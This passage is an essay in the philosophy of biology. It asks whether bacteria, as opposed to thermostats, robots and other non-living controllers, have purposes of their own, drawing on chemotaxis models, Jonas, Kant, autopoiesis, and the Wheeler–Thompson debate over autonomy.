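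The cell could be responding to the sugar itself or to the sugar's effect on its metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported experiments that seemed to show that it responds to the sugar itself. His bacteria did not need to metabolize galactose, or even take it in, to swim towards it. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list his main findings. Some chemicals that the bacteria metabolized extensively failed to attract them, while some that they couldn't metabolize did. Attractants still worked when other food was present. Chemicals of similar structure competed with one another as attractants, as they would if they fitted the same receptor. Some mutants could still metabolize certain attractants but did not swim towards them.

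If all chemotaxis worked this way, it would be a poor example of sense-making. A cell's metabolism would build its receptors and motors but have no influence on how they worked from moment to moment. The cell would swim towards food regardless of how well it was maintaining itself at the time, because evolution had given it receptors that usually pick out food.

Later experiments complicated this picture. In the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops attraction only to that chemical. Similar chemicals that the bacterium can't metabolize don't attract it, and adding another usable food prevents chemotaxis to all the attractants tested. There is similar evidence for *E. coli*. Adler had found that glycerol, which the species uses as food, didn't attract it, but Igor Zhulin and his collaborators observed attraction at similar concentrations.

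Egbert and colleagues asked how much of this behaviour metabolism could produce without receptors. Each of their simulated bacteria contains a catalyst that uses an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself, and decays if supplies run out. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A well-supplied bacterium tumbles so often that it stays more or less in place, while a badly supplied one wanders at random. Each run began with 100 bacteria spread evenly over a square 200 units wide.

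| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| One patch rich in both the energy source and the raw material | The bacteria gathered in the patch |
| The same patch, with a second usable food spread evenly everywhere | The second food kept them tumbling in place, so far fewer reached the patch |
| Two patches with different foods, and halfway through a chemical that blocks the use of one food | They stopped gathering at that food but still gathered at the other |
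| Food spread evenly, and halfway through a concentrated source of the blocking chemical | They moved away from the source |
| A food that is usable only with a compound found on the opposite side of the square | It attracted only bacteria that had already picked up the compound |
| The energy source and raw material increasing in different directions, with a toxin added | They gathered where the combination let their metabolism run well enough |

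The first four results match behaviour observed in real bacteria. The last two illustrate what metabolism adds to ordinary sensing. In the fifth, whether a chemical attracts a bacterium depends on the bacterium's history. In the sixth, the bacteria respond to the combined effect of several chemicals without a detector for any of them. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A bacterium steered by its metabolism would avoid either compound alone but approach the mixture, whereas a bacterium that relied on receptors would need special machinery to do the same.

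The simulation shows that such a mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence about how common it is. The researchers designed the chemistry partly to display the phenomena that interested them. Food never ran out in the simulation, and they left the energy used in swimming for later models. They do suggest that fumarate, a product of metabolism that acts directly on the flagellar motor, may play the catalyst's role in real bacteria.

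Thompson cites this model when he calls chemotaxis a case of autopoiesis plus adaptivity. The model supports the claim about adaptivity better than the claim about autopoiesis. The simulated membrane is there from the start, and the catalyst does not produce it. By Maturana and Varela's second clause, even a real chemical system built to this plan wouldn't be autopoietic. So the model shows that behaviour can depend on how well a system is maintaining itself, but not that the system has to produce itself completely for this to happen.

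It doesn't perfectly fit Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity either. The bacteria respond to how much catalyst they have, whereas the definition requires them to distinguish whether their state is getting better or worse. Egbert and colleagues report that adding a single reactant in a later version made the bacteria climb gradients, which comes closer to tracking a trend. In *Behavioral metabolution*, the same three researchers argue that linking metabolism to behaviour can let a cell immediately evaluate a chemical it has never encountered.

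Relying on metabolism alone also has drawbacks. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, used a minimal model to compare behaviour that responds only to the environment with behaviour that responds only to metabolism, and found that basic forms of each are limited in how they help survival. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively. Such a combination is probably good enough for the enactivist, because a bacterium can use receptors that don't respond to its present needs and still regulate itself, provided that its needs affect when it relies on them.

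### Jonas's ascent from metabolism to pictures

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas had already arranged living things in an ascending order, from metabolism through movement and emotion to the making of images. Each step puts more distance between an organism and the things it deals with, which gives it more freedom.

An organism stays the same individual only through metabolism, which exchanges its matter with the environment, so it must keep acting to exist. According to Thompson, Jonas thought this already gives every organism a "concern" for its own continuation. By "concern" he meant a feature of how the organism exists, which needn't be a separate mental state. Di Paolo thinks Jonas's account implies a need for active regulation, although Jonas didn't specify one.

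A plant usually has its supplies nearby, since its roots are in the soil and its leaves are in the light. An animal often has to cross a gap to reach its food. Jonas thought that movement, perception and emotion belong together for this reason. A wolf perceives a deer some way off and runs after it, but gets nothing to eat while it runs. Desire keeps the wolf running until it catches the deer or gives up, and fear similarly keeps the deer running.

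Jonas placed image-making above this and thought it belonged to humans. He imagined explorers on another planet looking for creatures like us, and argued that a picture on a cave wall would convince them that they had found some. To draw a deer, someone has to separate its appearance from the animal itself and reproduce it in another material, knowing that the result isn't a deer and provides no food. Someone who can do this can also think about things that are absent or don't exist.

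Jonas's ladder combines differences of degree with differences of kind. Distance can increase gradually, but making pictures isn't just a more advanced form of chasing. Bacteria don't fit the ladder well. They swim towards food, as animals do, but they can absorb it along the way and have no nerves. This suggests that movement, perception and emotion don't always arise together in the way Jonas described.

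### Nervous systems and cognition

Maturana defined cognition as acting in ways that are relevant to one's own maintenance, so every living thing has it, even without a nervous system. A nervous system only widens the range of interactions in which an organism can act. Thompson agrees that cognition comes with life, provided that life includes adaptivity.

Froese and Di Paolo set a higher threshold for cognition by requiring a nervous system, so on their view a bacterium can make sense of its surroundings without cognition. They argue that a nervous system can sustain its own patterns of activity, with norms that metabolic needs don't determine. A smoker's habit, for example, makes some actions feel called for and others feel wrong, and it can last for decades even as smoking damages the lungs.

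Thompson reports a similar view from Xabier Barandiaran, one of the researchers behind the chemotaxis model. Barandiaran thinks cognition depends on how nervous activity coordinates sensing with movement. The philosopher Fermín Fulda regards bacteria as agents that adapt to their environments but denies that they are full cognitive agents.

This disagreement is partly about the word "cognition". Thompson applies it wherever the norm of continued existence governs behaviour, while Froese and Di Paolo reserve it for systems with further norms. Both sides attribute purposes to the bacterium, so the disagreement doesn't affect the threshold for having purposes. But some defenders of life-mind continuity do accept another threshold, for cognition, well above life.

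### Feeling

Varela was ambivalent about whether simple organisms feel. In a 1987 discussion with the Dalai Lama, he said that an amoeba distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't and is sentient in that sense, but he doubted that it is conscious of pleasure or pain. Thompson's stricter use of "sentience" also requires finding things pleasant or unpleasant.

He sets out an argument an enactivist might give that all living things are sentient. On this argument, every living cell is autonomous, and an autonomous system that is also adaptive makes sense of its surroundings by responding to things as good or bad for it. Doing so requires feeling attracted to some things and repelled by others.

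Thompson accepts the first step but thinks the second is the problem. He finds no contradiction in the idea of an organism that responds to what is good for it and feels nothing. Feeling might still best explain what bacteria do, but biologists seem able to explain bacterial runs and tumbles without it. The argument also risks attributing feeling too widely. Immune systems and insect colonies may be autonomous in the relevant sense, yet people don't usually think of an ant colony as a single individual that feels.

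Arthur Reber and František Baluška argue that the first cells needed feeling to survive in a changing environment, because behaviour without it would have been fixed and reflex-like. They add that anaesthetics make some single-celled organisms unresponsive, much as they make people unconscious. Thompson asks why self-production and adaptivity couldn't produce flexible behaviour without feeling. The evidence from anaesthetics is also inconclusive, because these drugs affect cells in many ways and could make them unresponsive without acting on a capacity to feel.

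Restricting sentience to animals is also hard to justify. Thompson tentatively did so in *Mind in Life*, partly because he thought that feeling something required the ability to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with recognizing it as one's own. He had also suggested that the self-awareness involved in feeling needs a nervous system, without addressing whether a swimming bacterium senses its own movement.

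The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka make a more detailed case for animals, proposing unlimited associative learning as an ability that an organism could have only if it were conscious. An animal with this ability can learn to connect new combinations of sights, sounds or smells, link one association to another, remember across gaps in time and revise what it has learned. They find it in most vertebrates and in some molluscs and arthropods, including octopuses and honey bees. But they don't claim that consciousness requires this kind of learning, so its absence in bacteria wouldn't show that bacteria feel nothing.

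Thompson thinks that both sides face a circular problem. Researchers need a well-supported theory of feeling to find out which organisms feel, but they need to know which organisms feel to support such a theory. Godfrey-Smith looks at what bacteria do and judges that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson readily sees feeling there, and recalls that the biologist Lynn Margulis showed him films of microbes that changed how he looked at living things.

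Thompson concludes that the case for sentience in all life and the case for restricting it to animals are both inconclusive. He also sets aside whether something artificial could be sentient, so his argument doesn't show that feeling requires life. Anyone who thinks nothing can matter to an organism without feeling has to be as unsure about whether bacteria have purposes as Thompson is about whether they feel.

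## Why a thermostat's purpose is said not to be its own

Enactivists accept that a thermostat regulates the temperature of a room and can do so well or badly. They deny that holding the temperature steady is the thermostat's own goal. Their reasoning, in numbered steps, is roughly this:

1. A purpose is a system's own only if its norm, the standard by which the system succeeds or fails, arises from the system's own organization.
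2. Only a precarious, self-producing system generates such a norm.
3. Thermostats and other non-living controllers are not precarious, self-producing systems.
4. So non-living controllers have no purposes of their own, to any degree.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. The words "to any degree" are justified because the premises state what a system needs to have any purpose of its own at all. That wording would be harder to defend if self-production came in degrees, since a controller that made some of its own parts might then meet the requirement to a small degree.

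The argument gives only a necessary condition for having purposes of one's own, so its premises could all be true even if nothing, including organisms, had such purposes. To conclude that bacteria have them and thermostats don't, enactivists also need to claim that precarious self-production (together with adaptivity, for Di Paolo and Thompson) is enough to give a system purposes. Critics have mostly attacked this further claim.

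### Kant's tree and Kant's watch

The idea that a purpose can belong to the thing itself owes much to Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which Weber and Varela (2002) reinterpret in terms of autopoiesis in *Life after Kant*. Some of Kant's contemporaries explained rivers by saying that God had made them for people to sail on. Kant rejected such explanations and looked instead to the intrinsic purposes of organisms.

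He compared organisms with a watch. Every wheel in a watch is there for the sake of the other parts, but it only moves the wheel next to it and doesn't produce it. A watch can't replace a missing wheel, repair itself or produce other watches. A tree, by contrast, turns nutrients into wood and leaves, produces more trees, and depends on its leaves as much as they depend on it.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant*, an article on present-day theories of biological purpose, follows the philosopher Philippe Huneman in dividing Kant's view into two requirements. The first, design, is that the parts depend on the whole, as a spider's silk-spinning organs make sense only as parts of a spider. The second, epigenesis, is that the parts produce one another and so produce the whole. A watch meets the first requirement because a watchmaker planned the whole before making the parts, but it doesn't meet the second.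 A tree meets both, which is why Kant called an organism "both cause and effect of itself".

Feedback changes how a thermostat's parts move, but like the watch's parts, they don't make or replace one another. In many older models, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes an electrical switch, but the strip didn't make the switch and can't replace it.

Kant's comparison, however, is about where parts come from, while the argument's first premise is about where norms come from. For a watch, the watchmaker's plan connects the two, because it explains the shapes of the wheels and also sets the standard by which a slow watch is a bad one. Nobody holds such a plan for a tree. If the tree has a standard at all, it must come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the activity by which the tree makes itself. But this inference works by elimination and assumes that the tree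 has a standard, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that.

In the first premise, "arises from" has to refer to what sustains the norm now, because a claim about the norm's history would exclude too much. A nurse who gives an injection on a doctor's orders received that goal from someone else, yet it can become the nurse's own. Natural selection shaped the receptors of *E. coli* long before any bacterium alive today existed. Weber and Varela accordingly distinguish the apparent design that Darwin explained by natural selection from the internal purposes that concerned Kant.

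Many philosophers of biology would not accept this separation. On selected-effects theories, a heart is for pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* classes these theories as centred on design and reports a continuing dispute over whether they explain purpose or reduce it to a by-product of evolution. A selected-effects theorist can agree that a thermostat differs from a bacterium, but would say the difference lies in their histories.

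Kant supports the enactivist view only in part. He thought that human minds have to judge organisms as purposive but can't know whether they really are. He denied that any future Newton could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws. Weber and Varela want to go further and say that organisms really do have purposes. They think two later developments, the biology of self-production and Jonas's philosophy of the living body, allow this, but only together.

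### Serving a purpose and having one

In the essay on cybernetics in *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas argued that a target-seeking torpedo lacks purpose because it has no needs. The torpedo has something like senses and something like limbs, connected by feedback, but an animal's senses and limbs also serve its needs. Without needs, the feedback loop would still guide movement, but reaching the target would be no better for the system than missing it.

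Jonas traced need to metabolism. A machine exists whether or not it is running. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, he calls organisms "things whose existence is their own achievement".

From an organism's dependence on fresh matter, Weber and Varela infer that even the simplest living thing has a subjective perspective on its surroundings.

The dependence is ordinary biology, but a sceptic will reject the inference from dependence to a perspective, because "need" has a thin sense as well as a rich one. An engine needs oil in the thin sense that it will seize without it, and no one infers that the engine has a perspective on oil. Jonas would reply that a seized engine still exists and someone can repair it, whereas a cell whose metabolism has failed for good no longer exists as a cell. That difference is real, and it explains why the enactivists' second premise includes both precariousness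 and self-production.

Di Paolo applies Jonas's criticism to robots. Suppose engineers build a robot to keep half a metre from the nearest wall. Its sensors affect its motors, its movements affect what it senses, and this loop corrects departures from that distance. But the engineers chose the distance, and the robot's existence does not depend on keeping it. On Di Paolo's view, the purpose is therefore external to the loop, however closely sensing and movement are coupled. Enactivists would say the same of a language model that its developers train towards a target.

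### What precariousness requires

In a network of processes that depend on one another, a process is precarious if it would stop or run down without the support of the others, even if the surroundings stayed the same. The system is precarious if the processes that make it up are precarious.

This differs from being fragile. A wine glass breaks easily, but it will last for centuries untouched in a cupboard without doing anything. A cell that stopped making proteins would decline even in a warm, well-fed culture where nothing attacked it.

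Precariousness alone doesn't exclude a thermostat, because its switching depends on other processes. If the furnace fails, the room never warms up, the switch stays closed and the cycle of switching ends. A critic could therefore call the regulation precarious. The enactivist has to answer that only an activity has ended. The strip, the switch and the casing remain, and that activity never produced them.

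Self-production without precariousness wouldn't be enough either. Imagine a cell that produces its own parts, but whose parts never wear out or leak away. It could stop producing them at any time and lose nothing. It would have no use for food and no reason to avoid a poison that only stopped its reactions. In a system that meets both conditions, the system's activity produces parts that would decay if the activity stopped.

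### Set points and viability boundaries

A thermostat has a set point, say 20 degrees, and responds to the difference between that and the room's temperature. A cell has a viability boundary, such as the point at which its energy store reaches zero. The set point and the boundary each give a standard for what the system does, and both can appear in the same kind of equation.

One difference is that someone can change *r* from 20 to 10 by turning the dial, without changing any of the thermostat's parts. Moving the cell's boundary would require changing the reactions that maintain the cell or what those reactions need.

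A thermostat and a cell also differ in what happens when they fail. If the room falls to 5 degrees, the error *r* − *T* is 15 degrees, but the thermostat stays intact because nothing in it depends on keeping that error small. When a cell crosses its viability boundary, it soon ceases to exist.

Maturana and Varela made a related point about what machines keep constant. Many machines are homeostatic, meaning that they hold some variable within limits, but the main thing an autopoietic machine holds constant is its own organization. They also held that if a machine's output affects its input through its surroundings, the feedback belongs to a larger machine that includes those surroundings. On this description, the feedback loop belongs to the thermostat, furnace and room together, and someone describing it has to decide whether to include the radiators or the house next door. A cell makes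 its own boundary, so an observer doesn't have to decide where to draw it.

These contrasts are less clear than they look. Suppose a thermostat in an Arctic hut has circuits that fail below −20 degrees. By heating the hut, it keeps itself working. Its set point is still adjustable, but some settings would now destroy it, and so could a failure to keep the hut warm. The thermostat therefore has a viability boundary, and its heating helps keep it from crossing that boundary.

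An enactivist can still exclude the Arctic thermostat because it doesn't make its own circuits. If someone carried it to a warmer country and switched it off, it would go on existing without regulating anything. But the case shows that living things aren't the only things whose survival can depend on regulating successfully. A critic can fairly ask why it should matter so much that the thermostat doesn't produce its own parts, when its survival already depends on what it does.

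Organisms also have set points. The human body regulates its temperature around 37 degrees and raises that target during a fever. Enactivists count such targets as the body's own because regulating temperature helps keep the body alive. On their view, the limits within which an organism can survive determine what its set point should be, whereas a thermostat's set point is determined by whoever turns the dial.

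### Mossio and Bich's organizational account

Jonas's argument relies on what life is like from the inside. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich (2017) try to reach a similar result using only causes a biologist could investigate. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains their account, which starts from a distinction between processes and constraints.

A process is a physical or chemical change, such as the flow of blood or the breakdown of a sugar. A constraint shapes a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes. Blood vessels constrain the flow of blood, and an enzyme constrains a reaction. Whether something is a constraint depends on the time scale. Skin controls heat and water loss from minute to minute, but over about a month its material is replaced, so on that scale it is a process that other constraints have to maintain.

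An organism has what Mossio and Bich call closure of constraints, which means that its constraints produce and maintain one another, each by shaping processes that others depend on. The organism is still open to its environment, since matter and energy constantly pass through it.

Because of closure, an organism's own activity helps bring about the conditions on which its existence depends. Mossio and Bich define the organism's goal as those conditions, and conclude that for biological systems "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing". The definition excludes conditions the organism needs but doesn't produce. A fox can't live without prey, but it doesn't make rabbits, so the existence of rabbits isn't part of its goal in this sense.

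The account supports the claim that a thermostat isn't the right sort of system to have a purpose of its own. Its metal strip is a constraint, because it controls a current without being used up. But the strip and the switch don't produce or maintain each other, so the thermostat's constraints lack closure.

It is less clear that the account justifies calling an organism's existence a goal. Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno say that an organism should behave in certain ways because "otherwise it would cease to exist". A hurricane also dies out when it moves from warm sea to land, but it hasn't made a mistake. Defenders can reply that a hurricane lacks the required closure. That would explain why the account doesn't apply to hurricanes, but not why ceasing to exist is a failure for the things it covers.

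Development makes the goal of self-maintenance harder to specify, because an organism's own regulation can dismantle the organization that had been keeping it alive. A tadpole that becomes a frog loses its gills and tail and gains lungs and legs. If self-maintenance meant staying the same, as a simple version of the account has it, this change would count as a failure.

Bich and Derek Skillings (2024) respond that a developing organism's goal is to stay viable at each stage, and that no stage exists for the sake of a later one. James DiFrisco and Mossio (2020) say that an organism remains the same individual if one continuous causal process links its successive forms, even if it keeps none of its structures or functions. These proposals account for the tadpole, but they make the viability boundary something the organism redraws as it grows, rather than a fixed line around one set of states.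 The contrast with a thermostat, whose dial someone else can turn, still holds, although a cell's standard is less fixed than the simple energy example suggests.

Enactivists and defenders of the organizational account also disagree about what needs explaining. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* says that enactivists use purpose to explain life but never try to explain purpose itself. It likens them to Hegel, who held against Kant that mechanical explanations of life already presuppose purpose. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) recommend this "Hegelian stance" to enactivists as a useful reference. The position may be consistent, but it is of little help in arguing with someone who doubts that organisms have purposes.

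### Living systems as purposeless machines

In the book that defines autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela write, under the heading "Purposelessness", that living systems, as autopoietic machines, "are purposeless systems".

They argue that a machine's organization consists only of relations between its components and rules for how these interact and change. Given those relations and an initial state, the later states follow. An observer introduces purpose by considering the machine in a wider context, usually a use, and noticing that its outputs lead to a certain result. With both states in mind, the observer describes the earlier one as being for the sake of the later. This can be a convenient way to tell a listener what to expect, but the purpose is not something that operates in the machine. Any machine that behaves predictably can be described this way.

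Maturana and Varela apply this to embryos too. They regard an embryo as a complete living system at every moment, although biologists often describe it as incomplete and on its way to being an adult. Bich and Skillings also deny that earlier stages exist for the sake of later ones, but they infer that the embryo's goal lies in the present, whereas Maturana and Varela infer that it has none. The biology is compatible with both conclusions.

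Thompson says that an organism determines what it does and a bank machine doesn't. Maturana also rejected this way of separating organisms from machines. According to Villalobos and Ward, he held that the structure of every physical system determines how it responds to outside events. Pressing the button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the recorder's construction determines that music is what comes out. In this sense a thermostat determines its own behaviour as much as a bacterium does. Enactivists therefore have to rest their case on the source of the standard by which an organism's responses are good or bad, rather than on the fact that those responses depend on its own make-up.

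If Maturana and Varela are right, a thermostat has no purposes of its own, because nothing does. But that includes bacteria, so having purposes of one's own can't mark a threshold at life.

Maturana and Varela's view that living systems are purposeless has an awkward consequence for people. The purposes that observers assign to machines depend on how observers use them, and using something looks like having a purpose. Observers are living systems, so if they are purposeless too, it's unclear how anyone ever gave a thermostat the job of heating a room. Maturana and Varela mention in passing that some organisms seem able to set themselves a purpose in advance, and give themselves, writing their book, as the example. They could say that these purposes too exist only in descriptions, but describing something to inform a listener is itself an activity with an aim.

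On a more moderate version of their view, only creatures that can describe things and use them would have purposes. There would then be a line, but far above bacteria, and whether a machine could cross it would depend on whether it could be an observer.

### Circles, arrows and candle flames

Villalobos and Ward make the narrower objection that enactivists haven't derived purposes from the way organisms interact with their surroundings. They don't claim that organisms lack purposes. As they reconstruct it, Thompson's derivation uses two facts. An organism's sensing and moving form a closed loop, and its body makes it responsive to only some features of the environment. Sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it, so a bacterium's organization seems to give sugar its value.

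Against the first fact, they compare an arrow with a circle. An arrow has a beginning, an end and a direction, and a circle has none of these. A bacterium's sensing and movement form a loop, since what it senses affects how it moves, and how it moves affects what it senses. We usually describe the bacterium as directed at the sugar, but the part of the loop that runs through the environment is just one more link. We single it out because we watch the bacterium from the environment.

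Villalobos and Ward use a candle flame to argue that selectivity doesn't give a system a purpose of its own. The flame takes in oxygen and would go out without it. Nitrogen dioxide could also keep it burning, but nitrogen and argon could not. The flame is as selective as the bacterium, and nobody thinks that the flame values oxygen. Tea leaves in a mug and the fabric of a chair also respond to some things around them and not to others. Perhaps a closed loop and selectivity together produce a purpose that neither produces alone, but Villalobos and Ward say that enactivists still need to explain why they would.

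The comparison with a circle overstates how alike the parts of a loop are. Suppose a house loses one unit of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, and its thermostat supplies nine units for each degree the room is below 20. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 19, with nine units going in and nine escaping. If the outside air falls to 0, the room settles at 18 and the supply doubles to 18 units. If the supply had stayed at nine units, the room would have fallen to 9 degrees.

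When something disturbs this loop, one quantity hardly changes and another changes a great deal to compensate. That asymmetry belongs to the loop and doesn't depend on who observes it. It therefore makes some sense to say that the loop works towards a certain temperature, but having a purpose must take more than this, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push.

An enactivist could use the same test to show that a bacterium's behaviour has a direction. But the example that establishes the test is a thermostat, so non-living controllers can also have any direction that comes from the dynamics of a loop. This answer to Villalobos and Ward therefore can't place the threshold at life.

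The better reply combines regulation, which gives behaviour a direction, with precarious self-production, which makes the outcome matter to the system. A thermostat's behaviour has a direction, but the outcome doesn't matter to the thermostat. The outcome may matter to a flame in something like this sense, since a flame lasts only while it burns, but it doesn't detect that the wax is running low and respond. A bacterium meets both conditions. This also answers the complaint that two insufficient conditions can't simply add up to a sufficient one, since each supplies something the other lacks.

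Villalobos and Ward leave adaptivity aside, so they don't assess this version. It does avoid the candle objection. But it still assumes that ceasing to exist is bad for a system, and neither regulation nor self-production has yet been shown to make it so. Mossio and Bich's account needs the same assumption to treat existence as a goal.

### Knowing life from inside

Jonas thought the missing step couldn't come from science. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), an article on his dispute with the cyberneticians, reports that he grounded the reality of purpose in phenomenology instead. Jonas wrote that "life can only be known by life". We are living bodies and know from our own case what it is to want to go on living, so when we see a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we can recognize a simpler form of what we know in ourselves.

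He openly placed the break at metabolism. Weber and Varela quote him as saying that "every living being has it, no nonliving being has it". Di Paolo places the break there too, and acknowledges that the choice rests partly on insight from outside science. This makes the position easier to assess, because it separates the biological claims, which experiments could overturn, from a judgement about their significance that experiments alone can't settle.

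The appeal to experience is a strong reply to the claim that nothing has purposes. Weber and Varela argue that we can't deny our own purposiveness without denying that we are sentient beings. Anyone who argues that there are no purposes is also presumably trying to convince someone, which is itself a purpose. It is also reasonable to attribute purposes to other animals, since it would be odd if purposes had first appeared in humans, after billions of years of evolution.

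The case for bacteria is weaker. Continuity of descent makes it likely that human purposes had simpler forerunners, but it doesn't show that the forerunners go back to the first cell. We are also not very reliable at recognizing purpose. People easily see intentions in cartoon shapes that chase each other, and they would probably see them in a target-seeking torpedo too. Jonas would say that behaviour misleads us in these cases and that we would correct ourselves on learning how the thing works. But that correction would depend on knowledge of metabolism, and it wouldn't explain why metabolism should make the difference.

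Recognizing purpose from our own experience of striving is even weaker as a reason to deny that something has a purpose. Seeing something like my own striving in a bacterium may be evidence that it strives, but failing to see it in a thermostat is poor evidence that the thermostat has no purpose to any degree, because a person would be likely to miss a very slight or unfamiliar kind of purpose.

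## Whether the condition is life or self-maintaining organization

The case against thermostats relies on the premise that only a precarious, self-producing system generates norms of its own. "Self-producing" could refer to what a cell does with molecules, or to a more general kind of organization that systems made of other materials might share. The premise sets the threshold at life only if the term has the first sense, and enactivists have used it in both.

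### Autonomy beyond the cell

Varela worked out the general notion in 1979 and called it autonomy. Wheeler lists its three conditions. The processes in an autonomous system depend on one another to be generated and to hold together as a network. They make the system a unity in whatever domain they exist. They also determine how the system can interact with its environment.

The domain doesn't have to be chemical. An ant colony's workers raise larvae, which grow into the next workers, and the colony separates itself from its neighbours by social ties and territory. Thompson places the unity of a nervous system at the level of behaviour, because its basic job is to connect sensing with movement. He counts nervous systems, immune systems and animal societies as autonomous but not as autopoietic in the strict sense, although all of them have living cells or animals as parts.

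Autonomy requires more than self-organization, in which parts following local rules produce order without an overall controller. Birds form a flock this way, but they survive when the flock breaks up. Ants depend much more on their colony, which produced them.

The opposite of an autonomous system is a heteronomous one, whose norms come from outside. In *The Significance of Life in Grounding Cognition* (2016), Papp gives the example of systems that people design, build and control. Autopoiesis guarantees autonomy, since a cell meets all three of Varela's conditions. Theorists dispute whether anything can be autonomous without autopoiesis. Barandiaran complains in *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017) that they have too often treated the two as the same.

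### Thompson's two answers

Wheeler finds both possible answers in *Mind in Life*. Thompson writes there that an autonomous system need not be autopoietic in the strict sense, and gives the colony and the nervous system as examples. But he also writes that agency and meaning require autonomy, and that even minimal autonomy requires large molecules organized "in the autopoietic way".

If all autonomy requires whatever minimal autonomy requires, these passages conflict. A nervous system would then not be autonomous and, because Thompson bases cognition on autonomy, could not be a basis for cognition. No enactivist would accept that, so Wheeler takes the more permissive passage to be Thompson's considered view.

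On that view, a non-living system could make sense of its world. Thompson defines sense-making in terms of autonomy and adaptivity, so anything with both would treat some outcomes as better than others by its own norm.

Wheeler also tries to reconcile the passages by suggesting that perhaps the simplest autonomous systems had to be autopoietic, while later ones, such as nervous systems, didn't. That suggestion still requires an explanation of what autopoiesis contributed in the simplest cases. Wheeler describes autopoiesis as autonomy plus a physical boundary that the system makes for itself. The explanation of sense-making doesn't seem to use that boundary. A self-maintaining network has a norm of survival because it can hold together or fall apart, and adaptivity makes that norm graded.

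Di Paolo suggests that autopoiesis provides a distinct physical system to be "at the centre of a perspective on the world". Wheeler replies by imagining organisms whose smallest building blocks are autonomous but not autopoietic. He thinks their cognition would have as good a natural basis as ours.

This thought experiment shows that the definition of autonomy doesn't mention a physical boundary, but not that anything could meet the definition without one. Similarly, the definition of a ladder doesn't mention a material, but some materials can't be made into a ladder.

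### Parts that produce one another

Di Paolo also held that adaptivity must be built on autopoiesis, because otherwise an observer is merely attributing sense-making to the system. Thompson reported this argument with approval, so Wheeler takes Thompson to think that intrinsic purposes require autopoiesis.

The best defence Wheeler can find for this starts from Kant's idea that each part of a system with intrinsic purposes both produces the others and is produced by them. On this defence, perhaps only physical production is enough. Wheeler answers that the parts of an autonomous system needn't be physical pieces. A part of an animal society, for example, might be a level in a dominance hierarchy. Since Varela's first condition already requires an autonomous system's processes to generate one another, Wheeler concludes that autonomy may be sufficient for intrinsic purpose.

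The hierarchy is a risky example because its ranks depend on each other by definition. Nobody can be second without someone being first, but the first-ranked animal doesn't produce the second. Buyers and sellers depend on each other in the same way, so if this kind of dependence were enough, autonomous systems would be everywhere. A stricter reading would require the processes to cause one another, as when the result of yesterday's fight affects which animals challenge each other today. Wheeler's argument still works on the stricter reading, because the causes can be social rather than chemical.

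### A robot and a hybrid

Wheeler next imagines a robot that is autonomous and adaptive but has no autopoietic parts. The robot has cognition by Thompson's definition, but if intrinsic purpose requires autopoiesis, all its purposes are extrinsic.

Wheeler sees nothing in Thompson's account to prevent a robot from engaging in sense-making while its purposes belong to its designer, but this combination is close to a contradiction. Sense-making means responding according to norms that the system itself brings about. If the robot does that, it is hard to see why its purposes should belong to its designer.

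Wheeler worries mainly about mixtures of organism and machine. According to the extended cognition hypothesis, thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the body, as when someone relies on a notebook to remember things. If a person and a device together formed one autonomous, adaptive system, its purposes would apparently have to be partly intrinsic and partly extrinsic.

For an enactivist, a system's purposes arise from the activity of the whole, so it is a mistake to divide them among its parts. This counts against saying that the device borrows its purposes from the person, as some philosophers say writing borrows its meaning from its readers. The problem disappears if autonomy is sufficient for intrinsic purpose, but Wheeler points out that Thompson would then have to give up much of his reason for thinking autopoiesis is essential to mind.

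### Thompson's reply

In *Reply to Commentaries*, published in the same journal issue, Thompson (2011) largely accepts this solution. He says that autonomy and adaptivity are each necessary, and together sufficient, for both intrinsic purpose and sense-making. On this statement of his view, Wheeler's robot can't have cognition with only extrinsic purposes, because the autonomy and adaptivity it needs for sense-making would also give it purposes of its own.

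He answers the worry about hybrids with the example of an artificial limb. Its maker designed its function, but the limb can become part of the wearer's life, because a system with intrinsic purposes doesn't have to produce everything it uses.

Thompson also thinks Wheeler emphasizes the wrong boundary. A molecule that has just crossed a cell's membrane is spatially inside the cell, but it becomes part of the cell only if it joins the reactions that keep the network going. The boundary that matters is organizational, and autopoiesis is the case in which the network's processes transform molecules. This corrects Wheeler's description, but it doesn't explain why the processes must transform molecules, so his question remains in a new form.

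An organizational boundary is also less definite than a membrane. Thompson quotes his earlier remark that whether a system is autonomous or heteronomous depends partly on context and on the observer's interests, because these affect what counts as the system. If so, a threshold at autonomy may be less sharp than one at autopoiesis.

He says he is "unsure" whether autonomy requires autopoietic parts. Every known autonomous system has them, since nervous systems consist of living cells and colonies consist of insects. But this is only weak evidence about whether people could build one without them.

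Thompson also distinguishes two ways a function might not depend on its material. A sundial and a digital watch both tell the time, but by different mechanisms. An artificial neuron with the same electrical properties as a natural one would be the same mechanism in another material. He considers it an empirical question whether a nervous system's functions can survive a change of mechanism, and he thinks they may not.

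Thompson can conceive of engineers building an agent without autopoiesis whose loop of sensing and moving sustains itself. To be autonomous, such an agent would have to keep itself in existence as an individual under conditions that tend to break it down. It would also have to regulate its dealings with its surroundings, as a gliding bird uses the wind, and generate the norms for that regulation through its own activity. In 2011 Thompson judged that no existing robot met these criteria.

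Thompson's main reason for doubt comes from Froese and Tom Ziemke, who argue that such an agent would have to produce its own sensors, its means of acting and the mechanism linking them. Thompson finds it hard to see how anything could do this without something like a metabolism, but he adds that this metabolism need not use the materials of life on Earth.

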